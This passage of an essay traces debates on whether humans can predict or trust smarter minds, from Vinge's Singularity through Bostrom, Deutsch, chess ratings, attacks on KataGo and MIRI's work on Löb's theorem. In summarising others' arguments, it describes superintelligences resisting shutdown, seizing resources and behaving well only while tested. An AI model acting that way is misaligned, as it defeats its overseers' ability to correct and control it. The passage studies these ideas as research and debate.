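Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, replied that much of this had already happened. He compared rich countries to the High Beyond. They make products that other places understand but can't produce, because trust and reliable contracts allow more complex organisation, and they sell them for raw materials and art. He argued that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that a company is already a superhuman intelligence, whose human leader makes decisions based on far more work than any one person could do. Vinge recalled that when he first spoke about the Singularity in 1982,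 an audience member had made the same point and thought the event had happened centuries earlier.

A company can produce superhuman results without being an incomprehensible mind, because someone there understands each part of the aeroplane. But these people are human and explain things to one another in human language, so we can infer little from a company about a mind built from parts of another kind.

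By 16 September Vinge was ranking scenarios by likelihood. He put a very fast takeoff, arising from large numbers of small connected devices, at the top, and next to it the possibility that engineers never learn to manage complexity and no Singularity happens. He repeated that his two points left the form of the posthuman world entirely open, and said he liked speculating about it, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". Hanson, who had hoped for a definite theory to test, gave up the same day. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when there were superhumans.

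Hanson was partly right, since the two points rule out very little. But Vinge had also conceded, as Hanson wanted, that "unknowable" was not literally true. Vinge had agreed that thinking about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death if the transition was slow, and said he had built the Zones partly as a playing field for trying out the possibilities. Years later, Hanson published an essay on what intelligent machines would do to economic growth. By Hanson's account, Vinge praised its "spectacular insights" but thought that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part.

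Two people on the mailing list interpreted the wall differently. One, in a message headed *Re: The Singularity*, argued that Vinge feared writers might be unable to imagine the possibilities at all, and had never been worried about forecasts turning out wrong. Wrong forecasts are normal for science-fiction writers, and people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898 either. This reading fits the story of Campbell's refusal, where the difficulty was also one of portrayal. Michael Lorrey, whose message survives in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, thought the wall would retreat as people approached it, because they would be amplifying their own intelligence on the way and would see further. On his account, nobody would ever reach the Singularity. This doesn't help a forecaster today or anyone who declines to be amplified.

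### The event horizon

In a short 2007 essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools. The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology improves along smooth curves that people can extend into the future. The intelligence-explosion school takes its argument from Good. Yudkowsky named Vinge's school the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, which light from inside cannot cross.

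He gave each school a moderate claim and a bold one. The event-horizon school's moderate claim is that a future with smarter minds will differ from the present more deeply than one with better gadgets. Its bold claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. The moderate claims of the three schools support one another, but the bold ones conflict. For example, the event-horizon school's bold claim rules out extending a curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines.

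The label fits Vinge's 1993 essay better than his position in 1998. By then he had retreated to the moderate claim, though he kept the bold one as an intuition. Yudkowsky didn't accept the bold claim. He kept a narrower idea, which he later called Vinge's Principle, that one usually can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do.

### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

Bostrom returned to the question in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, which argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine therefore may not share a wise human's goals. Bostrom argued that people can still predict something about a superintelligence's goals, on any of three grounds, even though the enormous range of possible minds might seem to support Vinge.

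- **Design.** If its builders succeed in giving it a particular goal that stays fixed, it will pursue that goal, and the more intelligent it is, the more resourcefully it will do so.
- **Inheritance.** If someone makes it by copying a human brain into a computer, it may keep some of that person's motives even after it becomes much more intelligent.
- **Useful subgoals.** Whatever it finally wants, certain things will help. Bostrom listed staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, thinking better, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

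Predictability through design is Bostrom's 1998 argument with its condition stated. It is a strong basis for prediction if the builders know what they have built, but worthless otherwise. Predictability through inheritance has a similar weakness. Bostrom warned that copying or later improvement might corrupt the inherited motives, which is close to Vinge's worry about a mind that outgrows its former self.

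The subgoals are the main advance on the 1998 debate because they let someone predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing its goals. One could forecast, for example, that it will resist being switched off and look for more energy. Bostrom cautioned that this predicts only the kind of thing a superintelligence will try to get, not how it will get it. It might use methods that would never occur to us, perhaps relying on undiscovered physics.

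The essay about bacteria gives Vinge's side a better reply. Self-preservation presupposes a self, but the souls in that essay constantly merge and divide. Bostrom had considered this too. He described a population of programs that swap memories, skills and personalities as a "functional soup", and suggested that an observer might do better to follow its goals than its members. A chain of programs that serve the same end would then count as one thing, a "teleological thread". Alexander Chislenko had used the same phrase in his 1998 comment about systems that create one another for a purpose and then dissolve. So the forecast still holds without lasting selves as long as there are lasting goals, but it fails if the goals also merge and divide.

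Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely heavily on the forecast from subgoals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not, just as we know that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. They think a superintelligence that didn't care about people would likewise use up what people need to live, whatever its plans were. This conclusion depends on their view that present methods would produce a machine with goals indifferent to people, which many researchers dispute. Their forecast is compatible with much of what Vinge believed. He told David Brin in 1998 that his Singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity, and someone could predict that destruction and still know nothing about the civilisation that would follow.

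### Deutsch and the universal explainer

The physicist David Deutsch rejected Vinge's idea at its root. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argued that there can be no such thing as a mind different in kind from ours, which is to deny strong superhumanity altogether. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. To understand something is to have a good explanation of it.
2. People can create new explanations without any known limit on the subject. Deutsch calls them universal explainers.
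3. What holds an individual back is speed and memory, and computers and other tools can supply more of both.
4. So if anything has an explanation, people can in principle understand it.
5. To insist that some explicable things must stay beyond us for ever is to believe in the supernatural under another name.

Deutsch discussed Vinge by name and concluded that faster hardware could only speed up the existing kind of thinking. By his account, there is no step above us like the one between a dog and its owner, because the dog can't create explanations. Hanson had used the goldfish in much the same way, but he claimed only that he saw little reason to expect a barrier, whereas Deutsch claimed that there can't be one.

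Deutsch held that nobody can predict the course of anything that depends heavily on knowledge not yet created, because predicting the knowledge would mean already having it. People in 1900 could not have foreseen how nuclear physics or the internet would change the century ahead. Deutsch's limit on forecasting goes further than Vinge's, since it has always existed and doesn't depend on superintelligence. He argued only that people will be able to understand the new ideas when they arrive.

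Vinge's side can question the second step. Mathematicians have proved that a simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can run, but nobody has proved anything similar about understanding. Humans may have become universal explainers when they acquired language, as Deutsch believes, or they may just be unable to see which explanations they are missing.

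Being able to understand something in principle may not be enough to keep up in practice. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The computer had to check well over a thousand cases. People understand the strategy of the proof, but nobody keeps all the cases in mind. Deutsch would call the checking drudgery, and here he seems right. But suppose the strategy took a million pages to explain, and a new proof like it appeared every morning. Humans could understand any one of these proofs and still fall further behind every day.

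Deutsch expected people to keep up by adding speed and memory to themselves as the technology improved. But Vinge had counted this kind of merger with machines as a route to the Singularity. The two men would have described the same event, though Deutsch would have insisted that the participants were still people. They would also have disagreed about whether an enhanced mind could, given enough time, explain all its thoughts to an unenhanced person.

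## Predicting a stronger chess player

In May 1997, the year before Vinge and his critics argued about minds greater than ours, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Eliezer Yudkowsky later made chess his standard example of what people can know about a mind that outperforms them, and writers on AI safety have used it since. You can predict that the stronger player will win even though you can't predict their next move.

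### From page 47 to Vinge's Principle

Yudkowsky came to the subject as a teenager, when he borrowed Vinge's *True Names... and Other Dangers* from a library and read, on page 47, the sentence in which the world passes beyond our understanding. He recalled in September 1998 that he agreed at once and then thought he had found his life's work. A few months after reading the book he published an essay, "Staring Into the Singularity", large chunks of which he thought were wrong by 1998. He had been sure that the coming superintelligent minds, which he called Powers after Vinge's novel, would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. In 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first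 to hasten the arrival of such a mind and later to study how to make one safe.

What he eventually kept from page 47 is narrower than Vinge's sentence. Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI safety that Yudkowsky helped to set up, sets out the reasoning in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*:

1. Suppose you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position.
2. You could then make those moves yourself, and play at least as well as Deep Blue.
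3. You can't play that well.
4. So you can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

Vinge's Principle is the general conclusion that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play. An ordinary adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't surprise them in that game.

A reader objected on the same page that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to predict its moves. This is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its thinking, and over 1,100 years for a move that took it three minutes. The reader wondered whether such a machine is more intelligent than we are or only faster. In Vinge's terms, Deep Blue is weakly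 superhuman at chess, and the principle already holds for it whenever the forecaster has to answer before the game ends.

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it was trying to win because they had written the procedure it used to compare positions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind, in which, as you learn how capable an agent is, you become less sure of its actions and surer of their result. The page opens with Vinge's account of Campbell's rejection letter, then denies that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

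### Good surprises and bad ones

Unpredictable moves don't prove that a player is skilled. A commenter on Yudkowsky's blog post *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also hard to predict, and that the more such an opponent surprises you, the more confident you become that you will win.

Yudkowsky addresses this with an example. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, knows nothing about chess and picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any single turn, you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, but over a whole game you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play much worse. If your lists give outright blunders a total chance of 2% per turn, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of making at least one in forty moves.

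So your beliefs about who will win take into account that Deep Blue has searched for the best move and you haven't, but your beliefs about the moves leave this out. When Deep Blue plays something you thought unlikely, you should assume that it found a strength in the move that you overlooked, and expect to lose sooner. When RandomBlue plays the same move, you should assume that the random draw probably produced a weak move, and that your chances have improved. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would never be in this position, since it could follow every possible game to the end.

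Professional Go players learned this in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. An article about the match from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, describes professionals who thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early. But the program's goal was to win by any margin, and a large early lead turned out not to be the best way to do that. The professionals knew AlphaGo's goal exactly but still misjudged what progress towards it would look like.

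In the fourth game Lee found a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability. The program then made several replies that looked like blunders and were, and it lost the game. Someone who treated every surprising move as a sign of deeper insight would have mistaken those blunders for good moves.

### What a rating predicts

Chess has a formula for how confident a forecaster should be. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that the international chess federation adopted in 1970. If the stronger player's rating exceeds the weaker player's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

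*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so *E* is 1/1.1, or 0.91. For 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and *E* is 1/1.01, or 0.99.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 64 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 99 |

Each further 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. The formula doesn't separate wins from draws, so a score of 91 from 100 games might mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The statistician Jeff Sonas found that favourites in real tournaments score somewhat less than the formula predicts, but the general pattern holds.

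Even if you could guess a much stronger player's move correctly half the time, which is generous, your chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in a trillion. But if the player were rated 800 points above you, you could still bet on their winning at odds of almost a hundred to one.

Deep Blue is a weaker example than its fame suggests. It beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5, a score of 0.58, which corresponds to a gap of only about 58 rating points. Kasparov had won their 1996 match 4–2. Nobody could have predicted the 1997 result with much confidence, even knowing that both sides were trying to win. Chess programs became a good example only later, when they were hundreds of points ahead of every human.

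Ratings also come from games already played. A forecaster who knows that one player is rated 800 points above another is relying on a long record of games, mostly against opponents who already had ratings. The first superintelligence would have no such record. A forecaster could say that it would beat us at whatever it tried, but would have to base that claim on the system's design or its performance on smaller tasks.

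### The program that lost to a bad player

Elo's formula treats strength as a single quantity, so if one player is 400 points above a second, who is 400 above a third, the first must be 800 above the third. Experiments with KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, show that this assumption can fail badly.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker played it repeatedly and learned what worked. The attacker's training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, and the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

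The attacker won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't recognise that the ring was in danger until it was too late to save it. The attacker didn't play Go well otherwise, and ordinary amateurs could beat it easily because they didn't fall for the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player, without computer help during the games.

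By Elo's formula, a 97% score against KataGo means the attacker is about 600 points stronger. But KataGo is far stronger than any amateur, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no three ratings can fit all these results.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. The others were repeatedly alternating between training new attackers and retraining KataGo against them, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but new attackers won most of their games against every defended version. Most of the reliable new attacks were further variations on the ring.

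If you played KataGo without knowing about the flaw, the ordinary forecast that you would lose would still be right. The forecast fails for an opponent who has practiced a great deal against a copy that doesn't change. People facing the first superintelligence might not get that practice, since it could notice the weakness and fix it. Still, KataGo was superhuman for years before anyone found the flaw, so a mind can play at a very high level on average and still have simple weaknesses. Yudkowsky complained in 1996 that Vinge's Powers were implausibly easy to surprise, but KataGo makes blind spots like the Blight's look somewhat less contrived.

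### Grandmasters as pupils

Chess also offers evidence on whether people can understand what a better player knows, a separate question from predicting its moves. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025). AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

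The researchers looked inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that separated the lines it chose from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network would begin to choose AlphaZero's moves in similar positions after training on examples of it. It also had to be new, meaning that it didn't already appear in games between humans.

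Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. The result supports Hanson's side of the 1998 debate, since the grandmasters learned ideas that no human had thought of and could then predict more of AlphaZero's moves in positions of that type.

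The experiment was small. Four grandmasters took part, some improved much more than others, and there was no comparison group who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers had also thrown out every concept that they couldn't teach to the weaker network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of what AlphaZero knows can't be taught.

### Approving a smarter successor

Deep Blue's programmers trusted it to play well even though they couldn't foresee its moves. A machine that redesigned itself, as in Good's argument, would have to trust its replacement in the same way. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a MIRI report by Fallenstein and Soares, named this kind of reasoning after Vinge.

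The usual mathematical model of a rational agent doesn't help with predicting a smarter one. In the model, the agent picks the action with the best expected result. For a series of decisions, it works backwards from the last one, settling what it would do in every situation that might arise. An agent that could do this on the first day would already have computed every later decision, so its successors could hardly be cleverer than it was. The model therefore assumes away the difference in ability that makes the prediction hard.

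*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) proposed a model in which an agent may take an action only if it can prove that the action meets its goal. The paper called such agents "tiling" when each generation approves a successor with the same goal, as one tile follows another across a floor.

Imagine a program that controls the gates of a reservoir and must never let the water rise above the dam. It designs a successor that is much better at forecasting floods and that obeys the same rule, using the same axioms. The old program can't work out which gates the new one will open in a storm ten years from now. It might reason like this instead:

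1. The successor will move a gate only after it has proved that doing so is safe.
2. So whatever the successor does, there will be a proof that it is safe.
3. Whatever our axioms prove is true.
4. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

This statement refers to the successor's actions only with the word "whatever". MIRI's researchers built Vinge's Principle into their models by requiring an agent to reason about its successor's actions only in general statements like this one.

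The program can't prove line 3, although the argument looks sound. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □*P* means "the axioms prove *P*". By the theorem, if the axioms prove "□*P* implies *P*", then they prove *P*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states the consequence that a proof system can't prove its own proofs of a statement are reliable unless it can already prove that statement.

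Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct a sentence that refers to its own provability. The proof uses such a sentence, *S*, which is equivalent to "□*S* implies *P*". Assume that the axioms prove "□*P* implies *P*".

1. If the axioms prove *S*, they also prove □*S*, because they can check their own finished proofs. They then have both "□*S* implies *P*" and □*S*, so they prove *P*. The axioms can follow this reasoning too, so they prove "□*S* implies □*P*".
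2. Joining this to the assumption gives "□*S* implies *P*".
3. But that is *S*, so the axioms have now proved *S*, and can therefore prove □*S*.
4. From □*S* and line 2, they prove *P*.

*P* could be any statement. If the reservoir program accepted line 3 of its argument for every statement, it could prove both that opening all the gates in a flood is safe and that it is unsafe.

The difficulty doesn't depend on the details of the reservoir program. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, also become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

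### What became of the work

An agent can trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. But if every generation has to be weaker than the last, a line of self-improving machines soon runs out of axioms. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes two ways Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a fixed strength.

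Too much trust causes a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe agents that put off an important task forever. Suppose the reservoir program has to repair a gate but can do it on any day. It can prove that tomorrow's version will ensure the gate gets repaired, so it does nothing today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever repairs the gate.

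By July 2015 MIRI's researchers had designs that avoided both traps, but weren't satisfied with them. Abram Demski's workshop notes, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, list some of the remaining difficulties. In most of the designs, an agent that proved a hard theorem, wrote it down and read it a week later would know that it had once proved the theorem, but still couldn't conclude that the theorem was true. Many agents with a strict safety rule would also want to destroy themselves, because they couldn't prove that they would remain safe.

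*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reported that the results still covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one. In 2024 MIRI turned from research towards public warnings and policy. Demski continued the research, and in *Seeking Collaborators* he asked for volunteers and said that nobody was funding his work. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected value, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities instead of proofs. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his current project uses one mathematical model for human scientific and philosophical progress and another for progress by AI, to study when the first should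 trust the second.

The theory is still far from practice. Fallenstein and Soares thought real machines were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They chose proofs because they were the best available model of reasoning about something without computing it in detail. Today's AI systems don't follow a rule that permits only provably safe actions, so line 1 of the argument doesn't apply to them.

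### Proofs that nobody foresaw

In mathematics, people can already trust the work of a mind they can't predict. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A small core program accepts or rejects each step by the same rules, whether the proof came from a student or a machine that no mathematician can follow. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

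Readers of the manuscripts didn't need to foresee the proofs, and they don't need to believe that the model is honest or even competent. But they need to read the formal statement at the top and judge whether it means what the paper's title suggests, because the checker can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so it is easier to check.

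This is the best case for Vinge's 1998 remark that people after the Singularity could attain any goal they could state and objectively check, but it is a limited one. A mathematician can wait until a proof is finished and then check it, which Löb's theorem does not prevent. The reservoir program has to decide in advance whether to trust every proof its successor will ever find. And "the water stays below the dam" is already harder to state in a formal language than a theorem about prime numbers, because someone has to describe the rain, the river and the concrete. Nobody has come close to stating human welfare in a formal language.

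### If you don't know the goal

The rules of chess define a player's goal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's games because he knows what Kasparov wants. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can't predict each turn, but he knows where they will end up. If a stranger were driving, knowing that the driver was excellent would tell him very little about the destination.

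The board also limits what a chess program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice who can't imagine all the program's moves still knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. Machines that act in the world don't have such a clear limit. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which an automated search tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. The search produced a makeshift radio that used the tracks on a circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers. The researchers knew the goal because they had set it, but the search met it by a method that none of them wanted.

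One reply is that some things can be inferred without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. Anyone who understood the cables could tell that the machine's makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what it was for. This is the third of Bostrom's grounds for prediction, useful subgoals, and the part of the argument that doesn't depend on knowing the machine's purpose. The Blight is easier for Vinge's characters to predict, because Vinge gave it a goal that people in the Beyond could recognise.

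Yudkowsky and Soares build on this reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that nobody can say what a superintelligence would want, and compare training an AI to natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who sought out sugar because it gave them energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. No observer of early humans could have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it is hard to forecast the details of a trained machine's goals, but much easier to forecast that those goals wouldn't happen to require healthy, free human beings. If the machine then began to take what we live on, the chess comparison would apply, and we would lose without being able to say how.

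Critics have mostly disputed the book's account of how a conflict with a superintelligence would arise. The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, argued that natural selection is a poor comparison for AI training, because developers can choose what a system learns from, test it in many situations and correct it, none of which evolution could do. He also thought the book moves too quickly from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones, since a machine could want somewhat different things from us and still prefer a bargain to a war. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier objected that the argument depends on a sudden leap to superintelligence that the book does little to establish. If machines improved gradually, people could observe many generations of them and learn something about what they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a machine clever enough to be dangerous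 could also behave well for as long as it was being tested.

The chess example can't settle this dispute, because chess players are opponents by definition. It supports the forecast that you would probably lose to a far more capable agent if it were working against you and the contest started roughly even. Whether it would be working against you depends on its goals. The starting position matters too, since Elo's formula assumes that both sides begin with the same pieces. A master who starts a slow game with an extra queen would probably beat any program, and people would control the power stations, factories and armies at the start of a conflict with a new machine. That advantage would shrink as they let the machine run more of these.
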